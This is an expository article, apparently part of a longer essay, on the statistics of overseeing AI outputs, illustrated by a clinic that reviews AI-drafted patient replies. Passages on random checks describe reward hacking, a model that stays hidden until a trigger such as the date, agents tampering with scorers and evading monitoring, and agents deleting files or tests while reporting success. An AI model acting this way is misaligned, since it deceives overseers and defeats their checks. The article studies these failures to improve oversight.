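where each $m$ is the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best available rule, and $\delta$ is the chance that the PAC learner fails to. They also showed that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the transductive problem is essentially no harder than the PAC one. That left open the case of more than two labels, such as "send", "edit" and "discard". Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, has since settled it. The two models again need the same number of examples, up to logarithmic factors.

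"Essentially the same" is meant in a theorist's sense. With a 5% error target and 95% confidence, the last term in the formula comes to about 21,400 examples, or 1,070 hours of a clinician's time. Theorists count this term as small because learning without a perfect rule already takes a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, so the extra term hardly changes how the requirement grows. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, and the real difference may be far smaller. Part of the difference arises because the PAC learner has to succeed with high probability, while the transductive learner has to succeed only on average.

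When the clinic's messages come from one stable source, the clinic can't count on saving many judgments by not learning a general rule. The case for predicting only the given drafts is stronger when the source changes.

### When the new cases come from somewhere else

The clinic collected its verdicts in August, and it is now November. Without an assumption about how the August and November messages are related, a learner that must answer every case can't guarantee anything. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a guarantee is possible if the learner sees the unlabelled test cases and may abstain on some of them.

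The Rejectron algorithm first fits a rule $h$ to the August verdicts in the ordinary way. It then searches for another rule that agrees with $h$ on every August draft but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the November drafts. If it finds one, there is no way to tell from the August verdicts which of the two rules is right, so the algorithm rejects every draft on which they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining drafts until no such rule exists. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the November drafts, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

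Suppose the true rule is among those the algorithm can consider. It agrees with $h$ on the August drafts, since $h$ fits them perfectly. If $h$ were still wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the November drafts, the true rule would be a rival and the search would have continued. The algorithm never rejects an August draft, so it will rarely reject a new draft from the same source.

With $n$ judged and $n$ unjudged drafts, both rates are at most

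$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n} \log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. One is the share of November drafts that the algorithm accepts and gets wrong. The other is the share of ordinary, August-like drafts that it rejects. The total share rejected in November can be higher, by up to the proportion of messages that have changed. If flu and a drug recall account for 30% of the messages, the algorithm may have to reject all of those too, and it often should.

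These guarantees are weak for a clinic. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 judged drafts, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 17%. The clinic can demand an error of at most 5%, but the limit on rejections of ordinary drafts then rises to about 57%. Bringing both limits below 2% takes over a million judged drafts. Better analysis can't improve the general guarantee much, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some problems force the sum of the error and rejection rates to be at least proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, and with a perfect rule available, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $d/n$.

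The theorem does offer protection against an opponent who knows $h$ and picks the test cases to defeat it. The opponent needs to find only one mistake, which it can repeat thousands of times. A method that processes each case separately will accept every copy if it accepts the first, but a method that analyzes the whole batch can detect a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Half the test set consisted of near-copies of letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for abstaining case by case, had an error rate of 77%. A simple method related to Rejectron, which trained a classifier to distinguish test images from training images and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test set, kept both errors and needless rejections low.

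An AI trained hard against a reward model behaves much like this opponent, since it also finds a flaw and exploits it repeatedly. Checking its drafts as a batch after it has written them should make this failure easier to catch.

The guarantee holds only if the right answers stay the same while the messages change. The drug recall breaks that condition, because a reply telling a patient to keep taking the tablet was fine in August but is dangerous in November. Studying unlabelled drafts cannot reveal this change. Disagreement among clinicians also weakens the guarantee. If even the best available rule is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that both errors and needless rejections stay below 5%, because the limit is $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ for a rule with error $\eta$.

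Later research has mostly looked for faster algorithms. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule, which can be impractical to compute. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a series of efficient methods that make assumptions about the training cases but none about the test cases. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a running time for straight-line boundaries and bell-curve training data that grows as a power of the number of input features, with an exponent proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) presents a method that decides when to abstain by minimising the worst-case loss, and the method is efficient for linear regression.

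### Training a language model on the task in front of it

Large language models now use a form of transduction called *test-time training*. The model updates its weights on the task at hand, answers, and usually discards the update. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the output grid that goes with a new input. For each puzzle, they hid one of the worked examples, trained the model to predict it from the others, and made more training examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. Larger models have since passed these scores, but the comparison still shows how much a model can gain from a few examples of the task it faces.

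Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured this gain in two small models trained from scratch. One solved 40.0% of 400 puzzles with the best combination of pretraining and test-time training, and 35.5% with no pretraining, so nearly all its ability came from the few examples supplied with each puzzle. The other model depended much more on pretraining, scoring 37.5% with it and 19.6% without. Roughly twenty times as much training per puzzle raised scores by a median of 6.1 points for the first model and 5.4 for the second, but took over ten times as many GPU-hours. The clinic would have to repeat this kind of extra computation for every new batch.

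However, the examples have to be correct. In a similar experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the gain vanished when the worked examples had wrong answers. Test-time training can apply a clinician's judgment to a month's drafts, but any mistakes in that judgment would presumably carry over equally well.

A model can benefit from training again on relevant data it has already seen. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that this is because even large models are too small to represent everything accurately at once, so focusing on one neighbourhood of similar cases frees capacity. For each image they wanted to classify, they retrained the last layer of a classifier on the 50 most similar training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.3% to 72.6% without any new data. The benefit shrank as models grew, so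 the clinic may gain less from this with a frontier model than the ARC results suggest.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which is probably the purest example of Vapnik's principle. It trains an open model on one problem, for about $500, without trying to improve the model at anything else. On one programming task, it produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry on the same chip. This works because a computer can score every attempt by running it. The clinic has no such way to score a reply to a frightened patient. If it used a reward model instead, making thousands of attempts at one reply would risk the over-optimisation the clinic was trying to avoid.

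Some methods train on the questions without any answers. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports improvements of at least 20% on specialist knowledge from training the model to better predict the text of the test questions. Adapting to a single prompt is less reliable. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, attribute its failures to having only a few training steps on one piece of text, and train a second small network to control the size of those steps. Neither method provides information about what clinicians find acceptable, so the clinic would still need verdicts.

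Direct prediction also suits some judgments better than others. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses an experiment that trained similar models on the same ARC problems, some to write and run a program and others to output the answer directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better on fuzzier perceptual problems. By analogy, direct prediction may work well for judging whether a reply sounds dismissive, but checking whether a dose is right for a child's weight calls for an explicit rule.

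### Hidden rules and contradictory verdicts

A transductive method that labels one new draft at a time arguably learns a general rule. If we ran it on the 300 judged drafts plus each conceivable new draft in turn, the resulting labels would define a function on all drafts. Dughmi agrees that transduction and induction are essentially equivalent when there is a single test case and the learner can use any function. With several test cases they generally aren't, because a draft's label can depend on the other drafts in the batch.

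The clinic may well have an implicit rule, but it doesn't have to trust that rule on any draft outside the batch. No patient is harmed if the rule would give absurd verdicts on replies nobody has written. This protection disappears if the clinic starts training its AI on the verdicts, because training will push the AI toward the drafts on which the rule's verdicts are absurd.

The dependence on the batch causes a more practical problem. In the earlier example, the draft at 6 was acceptable alongside drafts at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the same draft is in a batch with others at 7, 8 and 9, the widest gap runs from 0 to 6, so the cut-off moves to 3 and the draft becomes unacceptable. What Rejectron rejects also depends on which drafts are in the test set. Because the drafting AI writes the whole batch, a change in how it writes could move the cut-off even if clinicians' views stay the same.

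The two verdicts are no stranger as predictions than a weather forecast that changes with new data, although at least one must be wrong if the clinic's standards haven't changed. They are harder to defend as a way of treating patients, because two people could ask the same question in different months and only one would get the reply. A fixed rule would treat both people the same way, though perhaps badly. The same worry about unequal treatment arises if moral judgment itself works from case to case.

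The clinic can use these contradictions to choose which drafts a clinician reads. It labels each draft with and without the rest of the batch, and the clinician reads the ones whose label changes, which is one draft out of five in the first batch. Once the clinician has judged the draft at 6, it joins the labelled examples and no later batch can change its label, though the labels of its unjudged neighbours can still change.

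## Checking a random sample of the cases in deployment

If clinicians read only the drafts whose labels keep changing, the clinic learns little from their verdicts about the drafts they skip, because it deliberately picked hard ones. Clinicians who read a random sample settle fewer doubtful labels, but the sample represents the rest of the month's drafts. In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called "learning the prior" that relies on random samples of this kind.

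A learner's *prior* is what it expects before it sees any data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why Christiano saw a safety problem in the priors of neural networks. Many rules fit the training cases equally well, and a network tends to learn one that is simple for a network. People who studied the same cases would often choose a different rule. The difference may not show until the network is given unfamiliar cases, so Christiano wanted people, rather than the network, to generalize from the old cases to the new ones.

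### Letting people make the jump to new cases

If there are few enough new cases, a person can study the old cases and then judge every new one, without any machine learning. When there are too many for that, people judge a random sample of the new cases, and a model trained to predict their judgments handles only the rest of the same pool.

Suppose it is November and the clinic has its 10,000 drafts. Clinicians judge a random sample of 1,300, which takes 65 hours instead of the 500 needed to judge them all. The clinic trains a model on 1,000 of the verdicts, holds back the other 300 to measure the model's errors, and has the model label the remaining 8,700 drafts. The model never has to apply a rule learned in August to drafts written in November. The clinicians decide how their standards apply to the new drafts, and since they have heard about the drug recall, their verdicts already take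 it into account.

The model's judgments depend partly on its own design, not only on the clinicians' verdicts. Two networks of different design, trained on the same 1,000 verdicts, would almost certainly disagree about some of the 8,700 drafts. Like ordinary image classifiers, the model also remains easy to fool with inputs built for that purpose. If the clinic starts training its drafting AI to produce drafts that the model rates well, the drafts will change and the clinicians will have to judge a new sample.

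### Cases that people can't judge unaided

This assumes that a clinician can judge a November draft. Suppose the clinic instead wants to know which replies will lead to a hospital admission within a year, and the evidence is spread over two million old records, more than any clinician can read. The clinic could train a network on them, but it would again be relying on the network to generalize to new cases.

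Christiano's full proposal adds a set of notes, $Z$, that sums up what the old data have to teach in a form people can use. A search looks for the notes that maximise

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z),$$

where $D$ is the old data. The first term is how plausible people find the notes before looking at the data. The second is how well people would have predicted each old outcome $y$ from its case $x$ if they had taken the notes as true. Models trained on samples of people's answers supply both numbers, since the search needs far too many of them to ask each time. People then use the winning notes to judge a random sample of the new cases, and from there the procedure is the same as before.

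Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some of those in the new photographs stand on grass. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", which fits the labelled photographs perfectly. Notes stating that rule would score as well on the second term as notes describing a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. But if people find the description of the dog 100 times as plausible, it scores higher on the first term by $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and people using it will recognise the husky on the grass.

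To compete with a network trained directly on the data, the notes $Z$ must contain everything useful that the network would have learned, and it isn't clear that all of this can be put into words. Explaining how to tell dog breeds apart is already harder than showing examples, and explaining protein folding would be much harder. Christiano at first imagined notes far too long for anyone to read, with AI systems finding and explaining the relevant parts, but later came to think that $Z$ would have to mirror the structure of the network. Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm and, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, later said on a podcast that nobody involved had a version that seemed likely to work. The simpler version, for cases that people can judge, doesn't have this problem, and a clinic could already use it.

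### Why a random check is worth something

Guarantees in machine learning usually assume that training cases and later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Random sampling seems to satisfy this assumption, but soon after Christiano's proposal appeared, two alignment researchers disagreed about whether this was its advantage.

The first argued that training and deployment always differ, if only because training comes first. A model could behave well until it sees evidence of the date, such as news that someone has factored a famous 617-digit number, and misbehave from then on. On this view, the proposal's real advantage is *verifiability*, meaning that for any answer the model gives, someone can work out what the answer should have been. Checking a random sample of answers therefore gives people a representative picture of how the model behaves in deployment.

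This looked to the second researcher like ordinary practice under a new name. Engineers routinely test models on held-back cases, which they call a *validation set*. If deployment cases are chosen at random for checking, they are split into a validation set and a remainder, and the standard theorem applies. The second researcher also did not see how verifiability solves the difficult cases. A model that waits for the 617-digit number will pass every check before the news breaks, and a clinician's verdict may depend on how hungry the clinician is.

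The first researcher answered that such a model has much less freedom when people keep checking at random than when they trust it because the data look alike. By the end the two agreed on most points. The check is valid only if the validation cases match the deployment cases, but the training cases don't have to match either. The second researcher concluded that matching validation to deployment is a matter of safety, and that how well training matches validation is a matter of capability.

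The clinic can see the difference by testing a model trained only on August's verdicts. If the model gets 40 of 300 random November drafts wrong, the clinic finds out that it is a poor model for November before relying on it. If the clinic instead tests the model on 300 leftover August drafts, the model may get every one right, and the clinic will learn nothing about the recall. The bound from a random check holds only if the model cannot tell which cases people will check.

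The two researchers still differed over whether a judge could rely on the model's reasons. The first hoped that a judge could read the model's answer and its reasons, and accept the answer if the reasons were convincing, without working the case out from scratch. That could save a lot of time. For example, a clinician who reads "this draft ignores the patient's kidney disease" can confirm it from the chart in seconds. The second researcher was surprised that anyone would want to rely on people being convinced only of true things. The clinic could run a small test of this by giving two clinicians the same drafts, showing only one of them the model's reasons, and comparing their verdicts.

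### How many checks it takes

If each draft has a probability $p$ of being bad, then $n$ random checks all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean checks:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 clean checks, the bound is 0.99%. If 1% or more of the drafts were bad, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 300 would come out clean. The bound is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ clean checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

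In the November example, if the model makes no errors on the 300 drafts kept back for checking, we can bound its error rate on the other 8,700 at about 1%, which still allows about 87 wrong verdicts. But the sample may well contain errors. One error raises the bound to 1.6%, two raise it to 2.1%, and ten raise it to 5.6%.

The formula also assumes that the clinic draws one sample and accepts the result. Suppose instead that it adjusts the model after every failed check and draws 300 new drafts, but the adjustments do nothing and the true error rate stays at 1%. Each sample has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so within 14 attempts the clinic is more likely than not to draw an error-free sample and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the model.

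Solving the same formula for the number of checks needed to catch at least one failure with 95% probability gives $\log 0.05 / \log(1-p)$. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with whatever scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, which would require about 373 random checks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which would require 72. These rates are uncertain, however. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the number of checks needed could be anywhere from 37 to 249.

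These rates come from 25 test scenarios that Gray Swan designed, and agents may cheat more or less often in real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. At either rate, an auditor would need to read about 149 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe case of that kind. Gray Swan tested different behaviours, so the two sets of rates don't show whether agents behave better in tests or in real use.

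Auditors can catch only the errors they can see. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. In a session that Zhang describes, an agent reported with a green tick that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Anyone who read only the final messages would probably have approved both agents' work. The same problem arises in the clinic when a clinician approves a draft without opening the chart. If clinicians overlook two bad drafts in three, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, 300 clean checks put an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of bad drafts, three times the figure that the formula gives.

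Of 300 random drafts, only seven or eight will answer one of the month's 250 messages about blood thinners. Even if all of those are fine, the upper bound on the share of bad drafts in that group is over 30%. The clinic can get a much tighter bound by sampling the group separately. If it reads 100 of the 250 drafts at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than five of the other 150 are bad. Even five bad replies about blood thinners may be unacceptable.

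### Failures too rare to show up

Christiano's proposal soon met an objection along these lines. Suppose that people check $N$ answers and then use the model for $10N$ more from the same pool. On each answer, the model has a $1/(10N)$ chance of doing something catastrophic. The chance that it passes every check is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%,$$

and the chance that it fails at least once in use is

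$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

A model that goes catastrophically wrong once in 10,000 answers will probably pass 1,000 random checks. It doesn't need to distinguish checks from ordinary use, so keeping the choice of checks secret doesn't help. The objection was about a model that follows such a policy deliberately, to get through training and do harm later. The arithmetic is the same for a model that fails unintentionally on a rare combination of drugs, which seems the more likely problem for a clinic.

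Checking a larger random sample is a poor way to catch a rare fatal error. If exactly one of a month's 10,000 drafts would kill a patient, a random sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of containing it. For a 95% chance, the clinicians would have to read 9,500 drafts, so sampling would save them little work.

Christiano agreed that sampling bounds only the average quality of the answers, and that failures too rare to appear in training must be handled another way. The proposal was meant to deal with an earlier problem: if people can't judge the new cases, the model may be wrong about them on average as well as in rare instances. Once people can judge them, they still face the ordinary problem of making the model robust, but they at least have a standard to use when searching for rare failures.

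That answer seems right, but the remaining problem is hard. Engineers can use *adversarial training*, in which people or another AI search for inputs that make the model fail badly and add them to its training. They may miss some. If each new failure took twice as long to find as the one before, starting from two seconds, the thirtieth would take 34 years to find, but a patient could trigger it by chance next week. Mathematical verification would rule out bad outputs for every possible input, but it needs an exact definition of a bad output. For the clinic, that means a formula for unacceptable replies to any message, which is very close to the general function it hoped to do without. Engineers can also look inside the model for the conditions that would trigger a failure, but this relies on people understanding what they find there.

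How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. *low stakes alignment* argues that when every individual decision matters little, good average performance is enough, and retraining on new cases handles change. Most of the clinic's appointment confirmations are like that. If one in a thousand gives the wrong room, a few patients get lost, so checking a random sample is enough. The same error rate would be much more serious in replies to people with chest pain, and 300 checks without an error can't establish that the rate is that low.

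## How conformal prediction puts an error rate on a single case

Random checks give the clinic one error rate for a whole month of drafts. Someone deciding whether to send a particular draft would rather know how doubtful the verdict on that draft is. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) described a way of measuring this that grew into conformal prediction.

The method tries each possible label on the new case and measures how strange the completed data set would be. Suppose the clinic has 300 judged drafts and one new draft. The method makes two copies of the data, one with the new draft marked acceptable and one with it marked unacceptable, and fits a support vector machine to each. In each copy, only some of the drafts, the *support vectors*, lie at the edge of the gap between the classes or on the wrong side of that edge. The rest could move a little without changing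 the boundary.

Suppose that when the new draft is labelled "unacceptable", 15 of the 301 drafts are support vectors, including the new one. If that label were true, the new draft would be no different in kind from the other 300, so its chance of being among the 15 would be 15/301, or about 5%. When it is labelled "acceptable", it isn't a support vector. The method therefore predicts "acceptable" with 95% confidence. The paper explains the remaining 5% doubt by saying that the prediction is right unless a £1 ticket wins about £20 in a fair lottery. More formally, for any $\varepsilon$, the chance that the method reports a doubt of $\varepsilon$ or less and is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$.

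A test of the transductive method on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data used 800 training examples and 100 test examples. The method made 5 errors and left one case undecided. An ordinary support vector machine made 1 error.

Both methods were right on the easy digits, which were support vectors under only one of the two labels. Problems arose with digits that were support vectors under both. The doubt about a prediction is the share of support vectors under the rejected label, so the method reports the highest confidence by rejecting whichever label produces fewer of them. But real data with correct labels can usually be separated using few support vectors, so the rejected label is typically the right one. Maximising confidence therefore tended to reduce accuracy on these digits.

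Gammerman and colleagues then let the ordinary machine make the predictions and used the two copies only to measure confidence. All the confidences fell between 88% and 92%, below the machine's actual accuracy of 99 out of 100, and the one error did not stand out. A second number, which they called "possibility", worked better. It is low when the new case looks strange whichever label it is given. It was at its maximum for 93 of the digits, all of which the machine got right, and the error was among the few digits where it was low. One error is weak evidence, but the idea makes sense for the clinic, since a draft unlike anything its clinicians have judged could look strange whichever verdict it gets.

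### Why a rank is enough

The group soon replaced the lottery with ranks, which are simpler. The clinic gives every case a score that is high when the label looks wrong for the case. Suppose that a new draft, with its true verdict attached, is exchangeable with $n$ judged ones, and that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Its chance of being among the $k$ smallest is exactly $k/(n+1)$. If $\alpha$ is the error rate the clinic will tolerate, it chooses

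$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and gets

$$P(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $S_{n+1}$ is the new score and $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest of the $n$ known scores. The new score is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ exactly when it doesn't exceed $S_{(k)}$, so the clinic can find this threshold without knowing the new score. Ties can only make the method more cautious.

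The most widely used version is *split* conformal prediction, which trains a scoring model on one batch of cases and sets the threshold on a separate batch, the *calibration set*. Suppose the clinic has a model that gives each draft a probability for each of three verdicts (send, edit and discard). Clinicians judge 199 fresh drafts, which takes about 10 hours. Each draft's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the clinician's verdict. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 200 = 180$, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score.

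Say that score is 0.75. For a new draft, the clinic keeps every verdict to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. A draft with 90% for "send" gets the set {send}. A draft with 50% for "send", 40% for "edit" and 10% for "discard" gets {send, edit}, so a person should look at it. The set leaves out the clinician's verdict 10% of the time. Only 19 of the 199 calibration scores, or 9.5%, lie above the threshold, because the formula also counts the new draft's score and allows 20 out of 200 above it.

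With fewer than nine calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the only set that meets the guarantee contains all three verdicts, which makes it useless. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and 0.1% requires at least 999, which take 50 hours of a clinician's time.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new drafts, whereas the clinic will probably calibrate once and then use the threshold thousands of times. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of the coverage, meaning the long-run share of sets that contain the right answer, for one fixed calibration set. If the cases are independent draws from one source, it is

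$$\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

With 199 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 86% and 94%, so among 10,000 drafts the sets might miss the clinician's verdict anywhere from 600 to 1,400 times. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which narrows the range to between 88% and 92%.

This guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If its scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the clinician's verdict 90% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* compares conformal prediction with a Bayesian method, whose coverage depends on its assumptions. The paper's experiment gave both methods an assumption that understated the typical size of the effects in artificial data a hundredfold. The Bayesian intervals, which should have contained the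 right answer 90% of the time, contained it about 15% of the time. The conformal intervals kept their coverage but became wider. The clinic could see that an interval was too wide to use, but could not tell that a narrow interval was wrong.

The same article shows what the output looks like for a patient with acute abdominal pain. Each possible diagnosis gets a *p-value*, the share of the $n+1$ scores that are at least as high as the new one, and the set contains every diagnosis whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$:

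| Diagnosis | p-value | In the 90% set | In the 95% set | In the 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyspepsia (the true one) | 80.56% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cholecystitis | 5.72% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-specific pain | 2.83% | No | No | Yes |
| Pancreatitis | 1.37% | No | No | Yes |
| Appendicitis | 1.23% | No | No | Yes |

The other four diagnoses had p-values below 1%. A doctor who mainly fears missing appendicitis would want the 99% set, even though the 90% set contains only the correct diagnosis.

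### Retraining for every case or training once

A clinic with only 399 judged drafts has to divide them to use the split method, perhaps into 200 for training and 199 for calibration. It can't use all 399 for both because models tend to fit their training cases too closely. Those cases would get lower scores than a new draft, so the threshold would be too low.

*Full* conformal prediction, which descends directly from the 1998 method, solves this by training on the new draft too. The clinic adds the new draft with the verdict "send", trains the model on all 400 drafts, scores them, and keeps "send" if the new draft's score is among the 360 smallest. It then does the same for "edit" and "discard". In the round that uses the true verdict, the model has treated all 400 drafts alike, so the rank argument applies. The results of the other two rounds don't affect the guarantee.

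| | Full (transductive) | Split (inductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs for 10,000 drafts and three verdicts | 30,000 | 1 |
| Judged drafts used for training, out of 399 | 399 | 200 |
| Judged drafts used for the threshold | 399 | 199 |
| Condition on the training method | Must not depend on the order of the data | None |
| Average error at $\alpha = 0.1$ | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Error for one particular set of judged drafts | No general guarantee | Usually near 10% |

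Mathematically, the split method is a special case of the full one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains that the split method is the full method run with a training procedure that returns the same ready-made model whatever data it receives.

The last row of the table shows a real advantage of the split method. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) shows that, when predicting numerical values, the full method's average error rate can hide extreme differences between training sets. The paper constructs a training procedure for which the prediction sets miss almost every time with nearly 10% of possible training sets and almost never with the others. The average error is still 10%, but a clinic that collected one of the bad training sets would be wrong about nearly everything. This procedure is artificial,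 and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the paper's bound is uninformative below about 38,000 judged cases. But its experiments also found that the error rate could vary a lot from one training set to another when the training was unstable.

The full method takes much more computation but often gives smaller sets. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) cites a 2018 comparison that found the two methods' intervals very similar in many cases and recommended the split method for its speed. The difference matters most when there are few judged cases, because the split method then has to train on very few. A compromise called CV+ divides the cases into, say, ten portions and trains ten models, each on all but one portion. Bian and Barber note that its guarantee allows an error of roughly $2\alpha$, but that in practice the error is usually near or below $\alpha$.

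### What the split form means for language models

Most conformal work on language models uses the split form. The full method would require retraining the model for every new message and every candidate answer, and an AI could write an unlimited number of replies to a patient. The split method's main drawback also matters less here, because a language model comes already trained and the clinic gives up little by keeping its judged drafts for calibration. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, for instance, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used five language models without further training. They left the conformal procedure unchanged and replaced only the score, which they computed partly from the networks' internal states.

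Because nobody can list every possible reply, these methods usually have the model write several and keep some of them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the answers whose reliability score clears a threshold, so that the kept set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. They point out that the error rate has a lower limit, because the model sometimes writes no acceptable answer. If the clinic's AI writes ten replies to each of 199 calibration messages, and for 16 of the messages none of the ten is acceptable, no way of choosing among the replies can bring the error rate much below 8%. The guarantee also applies to the set and not to any single reply, so someone still has to pick out an acceptable one to send to the patient.

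Researchers also call the split method *inductive* conformal prediction, and the name fits because the method produces a general rule. The clinic ends up with a scoring model and a threshold, which together assign a set of verdicts to any draft. The success of conformal methods on language models shows that, for exchangeable cases, people overseeing an AI needn't rely on a learned general function being accurate, but it is not evidence that they can oversee the AI without such a function.

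The full method better fits the name "transductive", though Gammerman and colleagues acknowledged that even theirs implicitly describes a general rule. The full method may yet become practical for language models, because they can learn from examples in their input without retraining. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) uses a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in this way, so trying a different label only requires changing the input. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a similar approach but leaves large real-world applications to future work. The clinic could put its 399 judged drafts in the prompt, followed by the new draft, marked "send" in one prompt, "edit" in a second and "discard" in a third. That would take 30,000 very long prompts a month. The clinic would also have to shuffle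 the examples at random, because a language model's answer can depend on their order and the full method requires that the order make no systematic difference.

### Errors that come in degrees

A set of verdicts either contains the right one or doesn't, but many of the clinic's errors are partial. Suppose the AI marks sentences in its drafts for a clinician to check, and the clinic wants to limit the share of faulty sentences the AI leaves unmarked. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the split method to losses such as this share.

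Let $\lambda$ be how readily the AI marks a sentence, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on draft $i$, here the share of its faulty sentences left unmarked. Let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss over the $n$ calibration drafts and $B$ the largest loss possible. The clinic uses the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the condition in

$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$

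and the expected loss on a new draft is then at most $\alpha$. With 199 drafts, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average calibration loss may be at most 19/199, or 9.5%. This is the same figure as before, because ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which every loss is 0 or 1.

The proof also resembles the rank argument. If the clinic also knew the new draft's losses, it could pick the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ drafts was at most $\alpha$. Since the new draft is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss would be that average. The clinic doesn't know the new losses, so it assumes the worst possible value, $B$. This can only raise the $\lambda$ it chooses, which never increases the loss.

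Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the system failed to mark. They aimed for an average loss of at most 10%, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. This is only slightly below the 10% limit, which agrees with their proof that, under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$.

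The clinic can also use losses that reflect how much harm an error does, but larger values of $B$ require more calibration drafts. Suppose a clumsy reply counts as 1 and a lethal one as 100. With 199 calibration drafts, the term $B/(n+1)$ alone is 0.5, so the clinic can't guarantee an average loss below 0.5 even if every calibration draft was perfect. For a limit of 0.1, it would need at least 999 drafts. Rare, severe harms are hard to rule out here for much the same reason that they were hard to rule out by random checks.

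If the clinic has several limits, it can compute $\hat{\lambda}$ for each and use the largest. For example, it might allow the AI to miss 10% of all faulty sentences but only 1% of those with a wrong dose.

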